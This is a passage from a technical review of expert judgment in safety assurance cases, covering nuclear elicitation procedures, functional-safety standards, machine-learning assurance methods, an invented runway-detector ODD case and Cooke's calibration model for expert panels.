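The templates also list defeaters with possible mitigations. One defeater is that SQEP are hard to find, for which the templates suggest training staff and expanding the team. Neither fully solves the problem, because a road safety course cannot replace ten winters of experience driving past the hospital, and a larger team helps only if the new members know something the others don't. For several other defeaters, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest deploying the system with limits on its use, which could also help here. If the company cannot find anyone who understands how its cameras behave in fog, it can record the gap and keep the shuttle in the depot on foggy days.

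In one of the templates' examples, a SQEP review identifies the defeaters. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a reader who lacks confidence in the panel may also lack confidence in its list of defeaters, but they caution against making the case disproportionately complex in response.

The templates list no evidence of independence for the SQEP claim, but functional-safety standards do cover it. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions. Its second edition (2010) requires organisations to ensure that everyone with safety responsibilities is competent for their specific duties, and to document that competence. They must consider factors such as the consequences of a failure, the novelty of the design, and the relevance of the person's earlier experience. The second edition of ISO 26262 (2018), the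 equivalent standard for road vehicles, likewise requires people to have skills and qualifications that match their responsibilities. Committees have been revising both standards, so a case should state which edition it follows.

Both standards require more independence as the risk increases. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SIL), of which SIL 4 is the most demanding. ISO 26262 has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), from A to D. The table gives the minimum independence required of whoever carries out the functional safety assessment, the formal judgment of whether a system has achieved functional safety.

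| Standard and level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| IEC 61508, SIL 1 | A separate person with no direct responsibility for the work |
| IEC 61508, SIL 2 | A separate person, or a separate department if the design is novel, complex or unlike the developer's earlier work |
| IEC 61508, SIL 3 | A separate department, or a separate organisation in the same circumstances |
| IEC 61508, SIL 4 | A separate organisation |
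| ISO 26262, ASIL A | No requirement |
| ISO 26262, ASIL B | Assessment recommended, by someone other than the author of the work |
| ISO 26262, ASIL C | Someone outside the team who reports to a different direct superior |
| ISO 26262, ASIL D | Someone independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product |

These rules are for assessors, so a company that applies them to an expert team is using them outside their intended scope. The ISO 26262 rule on reviewing the hazard analysis seems especially apt. Whatever the ASIL, the reviewer must have the independence listed above for ASIL D. The hazard analysis determines the ASIL, so a mistake there could lower the standard of all the later work. An ODD has a similar influence on later work, which is a reason to require strict independence even for a slow vehicle.

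A consultant from another firm may be independent on an organisation chart but still have a financial interest, such as the hope of next year's contract. American nuclear regulation deals with this more directly. In the 1990s the US Department of Energy hoped to bury nuclear waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada and had to predict how the site would perform for thousands of years. *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation* (Kotra, Lee and colleagues, 1996) set out how the department could use experts' judgments in a licence application. By then, critics had complained that the department relied almost entirely on its own scientists and contractors. Under the guidance, each expert should declare potential and perceived conflicts of interest in writing. The organisers should balance the panel and tell its members about one another's conflicts, but a conflict does not disqualify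 anyone, because in a small field that could exclude crucial knowledge.

Experts also need some independence from one another. Kotra and colleagues advise against choosing people with similar education and experience, who are likely to start from similar assumptions. For example, three camera specialists from rival firms might have no stake in the shuttle but still all overlook the same condition because they trained in the same laboratory.

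### Input sufficiency

The basic document here is a register of everything the team received, with each item's version, date, source and known gaps. An entry for the shuttle might read: "Hourly weather observations, airport station, 1995 to 2024, from the national weather service. The station is 9 km from the route and does not record ice on roads." A reader can see from this entry that the records will not show how often Station Road freezes.

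NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) recommends documenting the sources of the data, the conditions under which it was collected, and any caveats. The final report should also list all the data considered, including data the experts did not use. For example, if the team set aside a company report of three near misses in fog, the regulator will want to know why.

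Accurate documents can still mislead experts. Kotra and colleagues warn that the type of information experts receive and how the organisers present it may influence their judgments. The material should therefore cover the full range of views, and every expert should receive the same material in good time. If the shuttle company sends the team its own favourable trial report, it should also send the bus drivers' complaints about the junction.

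Nobody can know in advance exactly which sources a panel will need. Kotra and colleagues expect the organisers to ask the experts for further sources before judging begins, and to give the whole panel whatever the experts identify as necessary. The file should include every request and the company's response, with reasons for any refusal. A panel that requested nothing may have had all it needed, but a regulator could reasonably question how thoroughly it checked.

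NRC's 2024 guidance acknowledges that collecting data takes time and money and that experts can absorb only so much. It allows organisers to leave out data with little significance for risk, as long as they report this compromise along with the judgment. This is sensible, but in an assurance case the developer would decide which data are insignificant, so the team should at least see a list of what the developer left out.

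The file should also explain why the company asked for a judgment instead of taking a measurement. Kotra and colleagues say that expert elicitation, their term for formally obtaining judgments, is no substitute for data that an applicant could reasonably obtain. NRC staff had criticised the Department of Energy for relying on it too heavily, and they feared that it would become an excuse for not gathering more data. For the shuttle, a camera on a pole at Station Road would show within one January whether low sun blinds it, so the company should measure that and ask its three experts only whether the ODD omits anything else.

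### The verdict

The record should begin with the exact question. While preparing the 2024 guidance, NRC staff learned from interviews with colleagues that a common problem in earlier elicitations was making sure all the experts understood the questions correctly and in the same way. The shuttle team might ask, "Does version 4 of the ODD list every condition on the route, expected at least once in ten years, that changes how far the cameras can see or how quickly the shuttle can stop?" This wording includes the acceptance criterion and the definition of completeness. If the team refines the question halfway through, the file should contain both wordings and the date of the change.

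The members' individual opinions come next, written before they discuss the question so that a reader can see what the discussion changed. Suppose only the driver's list of missing conditions includes glare, but the final verdict is an unqualified yes. The regulator can then ask what changed the driver's mind. Under the NRC's procedures, experts may revise their judgments after hearing from others, but the organisers have to document the reasons.

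Kotra and colleagues write that a unanimous or summary opinion will generally not support a licence application unless the file also documents each expert's own judgment and reasons. A spokesman's account does not meet this requirement. If experts still hold widely different views after commenting on one another's, the results should include each view.

Experts should also be willing to put their names to their judgments. In a major NRC study of reactor accidents, published in 1990, experts could remain completely anonymous. In 1996, Kotra and colleagues made willingness to be identified a criterion for selecting experts. A named expert is easier to question and can build up a track record.

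The same document should include conditions and an expiry date. Kotra and colleagues say that an applicant should re-examine the results if new information could change the experts' opinions. Under the 2024 guidance, the panel also discusses how long its results will remain valid and what should trigger an update. The shuttle team might write that its verdict applies to version 4 for three years, and lapses sooner if anyone builds beside the route or if the shuttle meets a condition that the ODD does not list. The hospital's new glass wing would then prompt a review before the evening sun first hit the glass.

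### The nuclear procedures step by step

NUREG-1563 (Kotra and colleagues) arranges its requirements in nine steps. Subject-matter experts give the judgments, and two other kinds of expert organise the process: generalists, who understand the wider project, and normative experts, who know about probability, psychology and decision analysis.

1. The organisers define what they need to know and how they will use the answer.
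2. They choose subject-matter experts against documented criteria, which include relevant knowledge, a proven ability to apply it, and a diversity of independent opinion across the panel. Nominations can come from universities, professional societies and public interest groups.
3. They break the problem into smaller questions with the experts' help. All the experts use the same breakdown, so that a reader can compare their answers.
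4. They assemble the background information and add to it as the experts identify gaps.
5. They train the experts in the procedure, in expressing uncertainty as a probability, and in recognising common biases. The experts rehearse before the real session.
6. They interview each expert or team of experts in private, ask everyone the questions in a uniform way, and record the answers and the reasoning.
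7. They show each expert the results as soon as practical and invite corrections, without pressing for agreement.
8. If they need a single answer, they combine the judgments. They keep the individual opinions and show how each one affected the combined result.
9. They document what they did, why they did it and who took part.

An applicant may reorder or combine the steps. If a step is missing, NRC staff may ask for more information before accepting the results for review.

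The NRC's other main procedure arose from a disagreement between two studies in the 1980s. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated the earthquake hazard at 69 American reactor sites, and the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the power industry, did the same for 56 of them. Both used formal methods to obtain experts' judgments and had essentially the same data, but their results differed significantly. Reviewers attributed most of the difference to how the studies combined the judgments. The NRC, the Department of Energy and the institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which published its guidance in 1997. The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (NUREG-2213, 2018) is the version for new studies. Engineers have used the process in countries including Canada, Switzerland and Japan.

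A SSHAC study begins with an evaluation stage, in which the participants examine the existing data, models and methods. In the integration stage that follows, they build a model to represent the "center, body, and range" of technically defensible interpretations, meaning the central estimate, the spread of reasonable alternatives around it, and the extremes. A Level 3 study, which the 2018 guidelines cover in most detail, includes at least three workshops. One covers the significant issues and the available data, the next covers alternative models and methods, and the last gives feedback on the preliminary model.

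SSHAC also gives participants separate roles. Resource experts explain the data impartially. Proponent experts argue for an interpretation and defend it against challenges. Technical integrators compare the interpretations and build the model, while peer reviewers check the process and the technical content. An assurance case could divide the roles in the same way. If the shuttle team's brake engineer had designed the shuttle's brakes, the company could have that engineer explain them and have others judge them.

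The amount of work depends on the level. The table follows the summary in the 2024 guidance.

| SSHAC level | Main participants | Workshops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small team of technical integrators | Limited interaction |
| 2 | A small team of integrators, with resource and proponent experts | None to two |
| 3 | A larger team of integrators under a lead, with resource and proponent experts and a data team | At least three |
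| 4 | A panel of evaluators, and a separate team that facilitates their work and integrates their judgments | At least three, for all participants |

Peer reviewers at Levels 1 and 2 could originally wait until late in the study to take part, but under the 2018 guidelines they are involved throughout at all four levels. They can then catch an unbalanced panel or a missing dataset while there is still time to correct it. According to the 2024 guidance, however, frequent contact with the project can make reviewers lose their objectivity.

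The 2024 guidance, NUREG-2255, is the closest of the three to what the shuttle company needs. The NRC wrote it for its own staff, to adapt the older procedures to other technical questions, including qualitative ones. It does not replace NUREG-1563 or the SSHAC guidelines in their own fields. Its ten steps include a project plan, a pilot exercise and continuous peer review. In its version of the second workshop, the experts present and defend their individual judgments. A third workshop deals with the combined result.

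A company can scale this down. In one of the NRC's pilot projects, on coolant leaks between reactor systems, six experts served as both resource and proponent experts, gave individual interviews by video, and then met once as a group. The NRC also describes a small elicitation about ways of estimating times, where the experts gave no numerical judgments and the organisers needed no database. For the shuttle, written opinions from each member and two meetings, both with an outside reviewer present, might preserve most of the safeguards at a reasonable cost.

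An assurance case can borrow only so much from a seismic study because the two have different purposes. A seismic study is meant to represent the spread of informed opinion, which engineers can put into a risk calculation. The expert-judgment pattern requires a yes-or-no answer. If four members say that the ODD is complete and a fifth says that it omits glare, the company should check the objection instead of reporting 80% agreement. If nobody can check an objection, the company should report the disagreement instead of presenting the majority's answer as the team's verdict.

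### What a complete file can establish

Good documents can show that a company followed a process, but not that its verdict is right. Kotra and colleagues state that even rigid adherence to a sound process "in no way guarantees" that the judgments will satisfy the applicant's burden of proof, while an evidently flawed or poorly documented process will weaken them. For example, the two earthquake studies both followed formal procedures, yet their results were too far apart for both to be accurate. Even if the shuttle company's documents were faultless, we would still need experiments and the record of earlier verdicts to learn how often teams like this one judge correctly.

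A company can also learn to produce the documents without doing the work they are meant to record. If it knows that regulators like to see dissent, it can arrange for a team member to raise a harmless objection and withdraw it. The regulator can guard against this with little effort by interviewing one or two members. It can ask the brake engineer what the question was, what information was missing and what the team disagreed about, and compare the answers with the file.

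| Goal | Evidence in the file | Typical weakness | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team adequacy | Account of each member's work on similar questions | Job titles only, or experience in another field | Describe the relevant work, or narrow the question to what the members know |
| Team adequacy | Grid of topics against members | Several members from one discipline and none from another | Recruit for the empty rows, or limit the system's use |
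| Team adequacy | Reporting lines and written declarations of interest | Members depend on the developer for pay or future work | Add outside members and disclose the remaining conflicts |
| Input sufficiency | Register of items with versions, sources and known gaps | The team judged an obsolete version or did not know about a gap | Put the items under configuration control and repeat the judgment if necessary |
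| Input sufficiency | List of omitted material and of other experts' verdicts | The developer supplied only favourable material | Show the list to the team and let it ask for anything on it |
| Input sufficiency | Log of the team's requests and the responses | No requests, or refusals without reasons | Have members list what they need before they see the package |
| Verdict | Exact question, definitions and acceptance criterion | Members answered different questions | Have each member restate the question before answering |
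| Verdict | Individual opinions with dates, and later revisions | Only the consensus survives | Collect written opinions before the first discussion |
| Verdict | Each member's reasons and any dissent | A chairman's summary replaces them | Have members sign their own reasons, and check specific objections |
| Verdict | Conditions, expiry date and triggers for review | The case quotes the yes without its conditions | Copy the conditions into the goal and make someone responsible for the triggers |

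## Case reports and a worked example from machine learning

Developers of conventional software write down what a program should do, and a reviewer can compare the code with that description. In machine learning, a set of examples replaces much of the description. A developer who wants a car to recognize stop signs collects thousands of labelled photographs, and training derives a rule from them. Someone must then judge whether the photographs represent the roads well enough and whether a good score on them means the car will stop in time. Published assurance cases for machine-learning components tend to contain more explicit argument about the data than about the people who judged it.

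### ACAS-Xu and a standard still in draft

ACAS-Xu keeps unmanned aircraft clear of other traffic. Its original form looks up each avoidance manoeuvre in very large tables, which neural networks can approximate in much less memory. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) describes a hybrid design of this kind. Gabreau and colleagues, a group that shares members with the first, wrote their patterns for ACAS-Xu against a draft from a joint European and American committee.

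They support the draft's objectives with the outputs of the machine-learning development process, so a reviewer knows what material to examine. This partly addresses input sufficiency. Their abstract mentions no reviewers or recorded verdict, so a reader has to assume team adequacy and the verdict.

Several of the people who wrote the argument sat on the committee, but they warned that the argument was their own free interpretation of the draft standard and might have to change when the final text appeared. A regulator should treat that warning like a condition on a verdict and check the argument again once the standard is published.

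An argument from conformity also contains an easily missed expert judgment. Its premises are that the system meets the standard and that meeting the standard is enough. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of the second premise as "no system that follows this framework poses unacceptable risks". For ACAS-Xu, support for that premise would come from the committee, so the committee is the expert team. According to SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the standards bodies that set it up in 2019, its contributors come from industry, public authorities and universities. This is good evidence of the committee's breadth, but its independence is harder to argue because some of the companies that will have to meet the standard are helping to write it.

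The standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened a draft for comment from 1 August to mid-September 2025, when the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that June, still listed ED-324 as under development. EUROCAE's target date for a companion report with supporting information is 30 June 2027.

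The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules in parallel. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency published its first proposal, covering AI assurance, human factors and ethics, in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not responded to them. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation. In June 2026 EASA extended its concept paper, which serves as interim guidance, to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation. EASA had earlier managed a two-year research project to find concrete ways for developers to meet its learning assurance requirements.

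While ED-324 and the EASA rules remain unfinished, a developer has no final rule to cite on who may declare an operational design domain (ODD) complete, or what those people must have seen. The developer has to propose an answer and persuade the authority's specialists. Military developers face a similar gap. In *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart write that current regulations and standards do not cover the shift from rules to data, and they look to the civil work for a process.

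### The Confiance.ai workflow

In Confiance.ai's method, each goal pairs an engineering item with a property. Adeljouma and colleagues ask how each engineering activity could fail and use the answers to build the argument templates. The evidence at the bottom of a template determines which checks the engineer adds to the workflow, and tools from Mussot and colleagues turn the argument into a verification plan. Adeljouma and colleagues planned software that would let an engineer select an item, see the properties that apply to it, and compare the available strategies using indicators.

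Suppose the activity is writing an ODD. The output is the ODD, the property is completeness, and the obvious failure is that the writer forgets a condition. An engineer who chooses expert judgment as the strategy would get a plan to recruit a team, assemble its documents, ask the question and record the answer, while one who chooses field evidence would get a plan for trial operation.

This method helps most with input sufficiency, of the three goals, because the workflow already records what each activity uses. A verdict can appear as the output of a verification activity. The argument covers team adequacy only if the template's author included it. The method also depends on someone's earlier judgment in listing the ways an activity can fail. If that list is missing an entry, the tools will generate an orderly plan with the same omission.

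### Domain experts in AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, describes the experts' work more fully. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides development into six stages, each with its own argument pattern: defining the component's role, writing its safety requirements, preparing data, training the model, verifying it and installing it.

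The running example is a car's stop-sign detector. The safety engineers require it to detect a sign in 95% of frames once the car is within 80 metres, to report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and to place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Developers cannot train a model directly on these requirements, so they translate them into a minimum "mean average precision" of 0.90. This score, from 0 to 1, reflects how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are real, and how well the boxes it draws fit the signs.

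No formula converts an average of 0.90 into 95% of frames, so somebody has to establish that the translation preserves the original meaning. Paterson and colleagues name two common ways to do this: domain experts can review the translated requirements, or engineers can simulate a system that meets them and observe what happens. In the argument pattern, a single circle for the validation results supports the goal that the requirements are a valid translation, with a justification for the method attached. The reviewers' verdict goes in that circle. An author who wanted to argue that the reviewers were competent, or that they received complete information, would have to fit that argument into the justification.

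Domain experts also decide how much variation the detector must tolerate. For the stop sign, the developers list six features with a few values each:

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 degrees |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Obscured part of the sign | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

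These values allow 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The data must contain samples of every "viable" one, and deciding which are viable requires knowledge of the road. The table doesn't list snow, although the row for obscured signs might cover snow stuck to the sign itself. This shows how easily a reasonable list can omit a seasonal condition. The table is only an illustration, and Paterson and colleagues say that a real case must justify its choice of features.

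AMLAS requires data to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the example, the developers want to train a car for British roads using photographs taken in Germany with a different camera. They argue that the cameras have comparable characteristics and the same resolution. They remove the road signs that Britain doesn't use and add synthetic images because they have too few images of heavy rain. They also say that the people who labelled the images had training and that somebody checked a random sample of the labels. This is an argument for team adequacy, but it covers only the labellers, and the example gives no comparable argument for the experts who chose the features or judged the cameras similar enough.

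The verification pattern also covers independence only in part. It has an explicit goal that verification is independent of development, so that the final test images are new to the model. Domain experts help choose difficult images for this test, such as obscured signs in fog and low light, but the pattern has no goal about the experts' own independence.

Paterson and colleagues write that developers can derive appropriate behaviour only from a complete ODD, and that how to assure completeness is still being researched. Their pattern includes the description of the operating environment as a context element, with no supporting argument. They suggest adding a separate argument for why such descriptions are adequate, but leave it out of the diagram to keep the pattern clear. The expert-judgment pattern could supply that argument.

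Since York's example, other teams have applied AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system, a wildfire alert system and the AI Clinician, a program that recommends doses of fluids and drugs for sepsis. The hardest stages for the AI Clinician were defining the scope and the safety requirements. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what counted as unsafe treatment. This mix of disciplines supports the claim that the team was adequate, because no single group could have connected the program's output with harm to a patient.

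### Evaluation without a correct answer

Experts have an even larger role when nobody can mark a system's output right or wrong. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies to build templates for AI safety cases, and sorted the evidence into seven families. One family, expert-derived evidence, covers formal assessments by specialists, exercises that work through possible failures, and forecasts of new capabilities or threats. They classify 18 studies as using it explicitly and about 40 as using empirical evidence such as tests. They want expert evidence to come from people with diverse expertise and to include the reasoning, the uncertainty and the degree of consensus. These criteria overlap with team adequacy and the verdict, but Lee and colleagues present them as marks of quality instead of goals that the argument must support.

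For systems whose tasks have no correct answer, Lee and colleagues replace the claim that a system is safe with the claim that it is at least as safe as something already in use. In their case study of government tenders, two officials normally score each bid and then settle their differences. In the pilot, a prompted language model, GPT-4o, replaced one of the officials. Over 200 synthetic tenders, human pairs were inconsistent 3.0% of the time on average, and pairs of one official and the model were inconsistent 2.8% of the time.

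Lee and colleagues interpret this as no worse and slightly better. "No worse" is reasonable, but "slightly better" is too strong. If the percentages are shares of tenders, a gap of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a tender. If the two sets of results are treated as independent samples, chance alone could move the difference by about 3.3 points either way. The result is compatible with the model making the process slightly less consistent, though probably not by as much as the 5% limit in the case. The case describes this limit as predefined, but somebody had to judge it acceptable.

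Consistency is also a weak substitute for correctness. Two reviewers who both fail to notice that a bidder has no insurance still agree perfectly. The adequacy of the human pair therefore matters, but the case study mostly assumes it. Lee and colleagues omit an argument for using human reviewers as the benchmark because procurement policy has already accepted them. They are more open about the inputs. The model received each tender with the scoring criteria, and both kinds of pair followed the same protocol. The evidence they list includes expert review summaries, which supply the verdict.

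### Feasibility and safety

These reports are good evidence that developers can build such arguments for real components, and in some cases carry them through every stage. They also show where people struggled, which helps the next team plan. They are much weaker evidence that the resulting systems are safer. Showing that would require comparing the accident or error rates of similar systems developed with and without assurance cases, and none of the reports does this. Companies are also less likely to publish cases they abandoned halfway.

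AMLAS has been applied to a program that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. After the program entered clinical use, the operators' process for noticing problems revealed a hazard that the design work had missed. The program could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue on its map. Paterson and colleagues report that this led to a new look at the original hazard analysis.

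### An illustrative case: the ODD of a runway detector

In this invented case, a manufacturer fits a camera and a neural network to a small cargo aircraft. During the approach, the network finds the runway in the camera image, and a display shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the centreline. The pilot can see the runway and can ignore the display. The manufacturer claims that version 2.3 of the detector's ODD is complete.

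The subject is realistic. The FAA's July 2026 report on a learned runway alignment system uses the Overarching Properties, three general properties that could replace long lists of certification objectives. One of them, intent, concerns whether the description of what a system should do is correct and complete. The manufacturer must answer a similar question about operating conditions.

```
Goal: Version 2.3 of the runway detector's ODD is complete
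    Context: "Complete" means that the ODD lists every condition that could
             make the detector miss the runway, or misplace its centreline
             by more than 3 m, during the last 3 km of an approach
    Context: The team may ignore conditions expected on fewer than
             1 approach in 100,000
    Context: Daylight approaches to 40 named airports
    Strategy: Argue by expert judgment
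        Justification: The team found 7 of 8 conditions that the company
                       had deleted from an older ODD
        Goal (team adequacy): The five members have the competence, breadth
                       and independence needed to judge completeness
        Goal (input sufficiency): The team received the correct and complete
                       information needed to judge completeness
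        Goal (verdict): The team concluded that version 2.3 is complete
```

The fleet will make about 50,000 approaches a year, so the criterion lets the team ignore anything it expects to happen less than once in two years. That would be too lenient for an automatic landing system, but here a pilot watches the runway throughout.

The justification comes from a rehearsal in which the company removed eight conditions from the ODD of an older product and asked the team what was missing. The team found seven, which shows that its members can tell the company that an ODD is incomplete and are reasonably good at spotting conditions that somebody already knew about. Conditions that nobody at the company has thought of are probably harder to find.

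| Team member | Relevant work | Declared interest |
|---|---|---|
| Optics specialist | Eight years measuring glare on aircraft cameras | Fixed fee from the manufacturer |
| Training captain | Has landed at 31 of the 40 airports | Employer may buy the aircraft |
| Machine-learning engineer | Studies errors in image-recognition networks | Works for the manufacturer on another product |
| Aerodrome inspector | Inspects runway surfaces, markings and lights | None |
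| Safety analyst, in the chair | Led hazard analyses for two landing aids | Works for the manufacturer, but reports to a different director |

The engineer who wrote the ODD attends to explain it and has no vote. The team receives six items.

| Input | Coverage | Known gaps in the register |
|---|---|---|
| ODD version 2.3 | 34 conditions under six headings | None |
| Airport survey | Surfaces, markings and surroundings at all 40 airports | Two entries predate resurfacing |
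| Weather observations | Hourly, for ten years | Stations do not measure visibility along the approach |
| Flight-test video | 310 approaches in sun, cloud, rain and haze | None |
| Laboratory camera tests | Glare, vibration and temperature | Dry window only |
| Pilots' reports | 63 cases of mistaking a taxiway or road for a runway | Reporting is voluntary |

The question reads: "Does version 2.3 list every condition, expected on at least 1 approach in 100,000 at the 40 airports, that could make the detector miss the runway or misplace its centreline by more than 3 metres in the last 3 kilometres?" Each member answers in writing before the first meeting. The file keeps those answers and the final record:

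| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | Four members answer yes and one answers no |
| Main reason for yes | The ODD covers every weather type in the observations, every surface in the survey and every cause of confusion in the pilots' reports |
| Condition | The operator stops using the detector at any airport whose runway has temporary markings |
| Dissent (training captain) | The ODD omits water that stays on the camera window after the aircraft has left the rain |
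| Expiry | Two years, or any change to the camera, its window or the list of airports |

The aerodrome inspector asked for the condition because contractors lay out temporary markings in too many ways for an ODD to list. The manufacturer has to copy that condition into the top goal and assign someone to check airport notices before each flight.

The other members thought that the ODD's entries for rain covered the captain's objection. The captain replied that an aircraft can fly out of a shower into clear air with water still streaked across the window, and the ODD would then record the rain as "none". The manufacturer can settle this by spraying a window and replaying recorded approaches through it. If the centreline stays within 3 metres, the manufacturer has answered the objection and can add the report to the file. If it doesn't, version 2.3 is incomplete and the four who supported the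 verdict goal were wrong.

### When the team has no data on snow

The regulator now opens the flight-test folder and notices that the first approach took place on 12 April and the last on 9 October. None of the 310 videos shows a snow-covered runway. The register recorded no gaps in the video, and the request log shows that nobody on the team asked for winter approaches.

The ODD covers snow only indirectly, by listing the runway surface as "dry, wet or contaminated". In aviation, a contaminated runway is one with snow, slush, ice or standing water on it. All five members took this to be enough, but without images they could not tell whether all snow affects the detector in the same way. A thin layer may hide the painted markings and leave the edges visible, while a deep layer hides both. A snowplough leaves bright banks beside the runway, which the network might mistake for the runway's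 edges. If these situations affect the detector differently, the ODD needs more than the word "contaminated" to describe them.

The gap is too large to ignore under the criterion. According to the weather records, about 1 in 200 approaches would be to a snow-covered runway, which is 500 times the limit below which the team may leave a condition out.

The discovery of the missing videos makes the input-sufficiency goal false as written. The verdict goal is still true, because four members did answer yes. The members are also as qualified as before, although the regulator may wonder why none of them asked about the videos. The discovery therefore undercuts the claim of completeness by weakening its support, but does not rebut it by showing that it is false.

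One repair is to film approaches at several northern airports for a winter and ask the team again. A quicker one is to exclude snow from version 2.4 and have the team confirm its verdict on the narrower document. The argument then needs a further goal:

```
Goal: Version 2.4 of the ODD is complete for runways free of snow
    (Team, inputs and a new verdict, as before)
Goal: Nobody uses the detector when snow covers any part of the runway
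    Solution: Trial of the procedure for checking runway reports
    Solution: Test of the switch that disables the display
```

An assumption oval that reads "The runway is free of snow" is not enough on its own, since the manufacturer knows this will be untrue hundreds of times a year. The University of York's SACE guidance treats operation outside the intended domain as a separate stage. Developers have to assure that the system recognizes the boundary, crosses it safely, and can keep risk low on the other side. For the runway detector, most of this is simple because the pilot can land without the display, but the product becomes less useful in winter at airports where snow is common.

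### Moving parts of the claim to testing

The snow episode suggests leaving less to the team's judgment. Much of what the five members judged all at once can be split into separate goals supported by calculations or tests.

| Part of the completeness claim | Test or calculation | Judgment that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The ODD covers all recorded weather | Compare it with ten years of observations | Whether the stations record what matters to a camera |
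| The ODD covers all angles of direct sun | Calculate the sun's position for every runway and minute of the year | Whether reflections need their own entries |
| Each entry describes a single condition | Test the detector at several points within the entry | Which points to choose |
| Water on the window has no significant effect | Spray the window and replay approaches | Whether the spray resembles rain at flying speed |

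Trial flights can provide little evidence about how rare unlisted conditions are. By the 3/*n* rule, 310 approaches without one would support an upper limit on their rate of only about 1 in 100. Reaching the criterion of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 approaches, or six years of flying by the whole fleet.

The team then only has to decide whether the detector is sensitive to any kind of condition not covered by the weather records, the airport survey, the sun calculations or the pilots' reports. Five people can discuss that properly in a day. The captain's wet window is a good example of what they might find, because it depends on where the aircraft was a minute earlier, which no weather station records.

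## Experiments on how accurate expert verdicts are

The case for the runway detector still rests partly on the judgment of five people, even after every test and calculation. The expert-judgment pattern assumes that such people, given the right information, are usually correct. Researchers have checked this assumption by asking experts questions whose answers became known later. In most of the experiments, the experts estimated numbers, such as a cost or a concentration, and many were far too sure of their answers.

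### Where expertise is reliable

Experts are well calibrated if the things they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. Weather forecasters are the usual example. They forecast rain every day and learn the next day whether they were right.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent decades documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied firefighters whose quick judgments saved lives. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition is trustworthy when the environment is regular enough to learn and the person has practiced for a long time with prompt feedback, and that feeling confident is no sign that these conditions hold.

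The shuttle team's bus driver meets both conditions when judging how a bus brakes on wet leaves, because the driver sees the result within seconds. Hardly anyone gets such practice at judging whether an operational design domain (ODD) is complete. A missing operating condition may be discovered years later or never, and the people who overlooked it may not hear about it. A regulator therefore has more reason to trust the team's judgment about a particular operating condition than its judgment that the list is complete.

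Experience helps within a field. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical training institution did significantly better than its students on technical questions. But Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, report that experts do no better than other people on almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, and that their answers to these do not predict how well they judge matters in their own field. A company that wants to test its team therefore has to write questions about the team's own work.

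### Cooke's classical model

In 1988 the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed a way to run such a test, now known as the classical model. Analysts add seed questions to the questions they care about. They know the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the experts do not. Experts who do well on the seed questions then get more weight on the others.

For instance, the shuttle company might want to estimate how far away its camera can detect a cyclist in fog. It asks three engineers, and adds ten seed questions about tests whose results it has not released. For each question, each engineer gives three distances, chosen so that the true value has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. The three distances divide the range of possible values into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%,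 45% and 5% of the true values in the long run.

Over ten questions, about one true value should fall outside the range from the first distance to the third. Colson and Cooke calculate that a well-calibrated expert would see three or more fall outside with a probability of 0.07, four or more with a probability of 0.01, and five or more with a probability of 0.002. The model's calibration score, also called statistical accuracy, extends this idea to all four bins. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formulas:

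```
Calibration score:   C = P( χ²₃ ≥ 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ) )
Information score:   I = average over the seed questions of Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)
Weight:              proportional to C × I if C ≥ α, otherwise zero
```

Here N is the number of seed questions, pₖ is the share of true values that should fall in bin k, and sₖ is the share that did. χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, which describes roughly how far a perfectly calibrated expert's results would differ from the expected shares by chance. A value of C near zero means that chance is a poor explanation for the mismatch.

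The information score is higher when an expert gives a narrower range. The analysts fix a plausible range for each question, and rₖ is the fraction of that range covered by bin k. If the plausible range runs from 0 to 100 metres, an engineer who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15 on that question, and one who answers 10, 50 and 90 scores 0.04. Finally, the analysts choose the cut-off α that gives the combined answer its best score on the seed questions.

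The table shows invented results for the three engineers, with α set at 0.05.

| Engineer | True values in the four bins | C | I | C × I | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 77% |
| Ben | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 23% |
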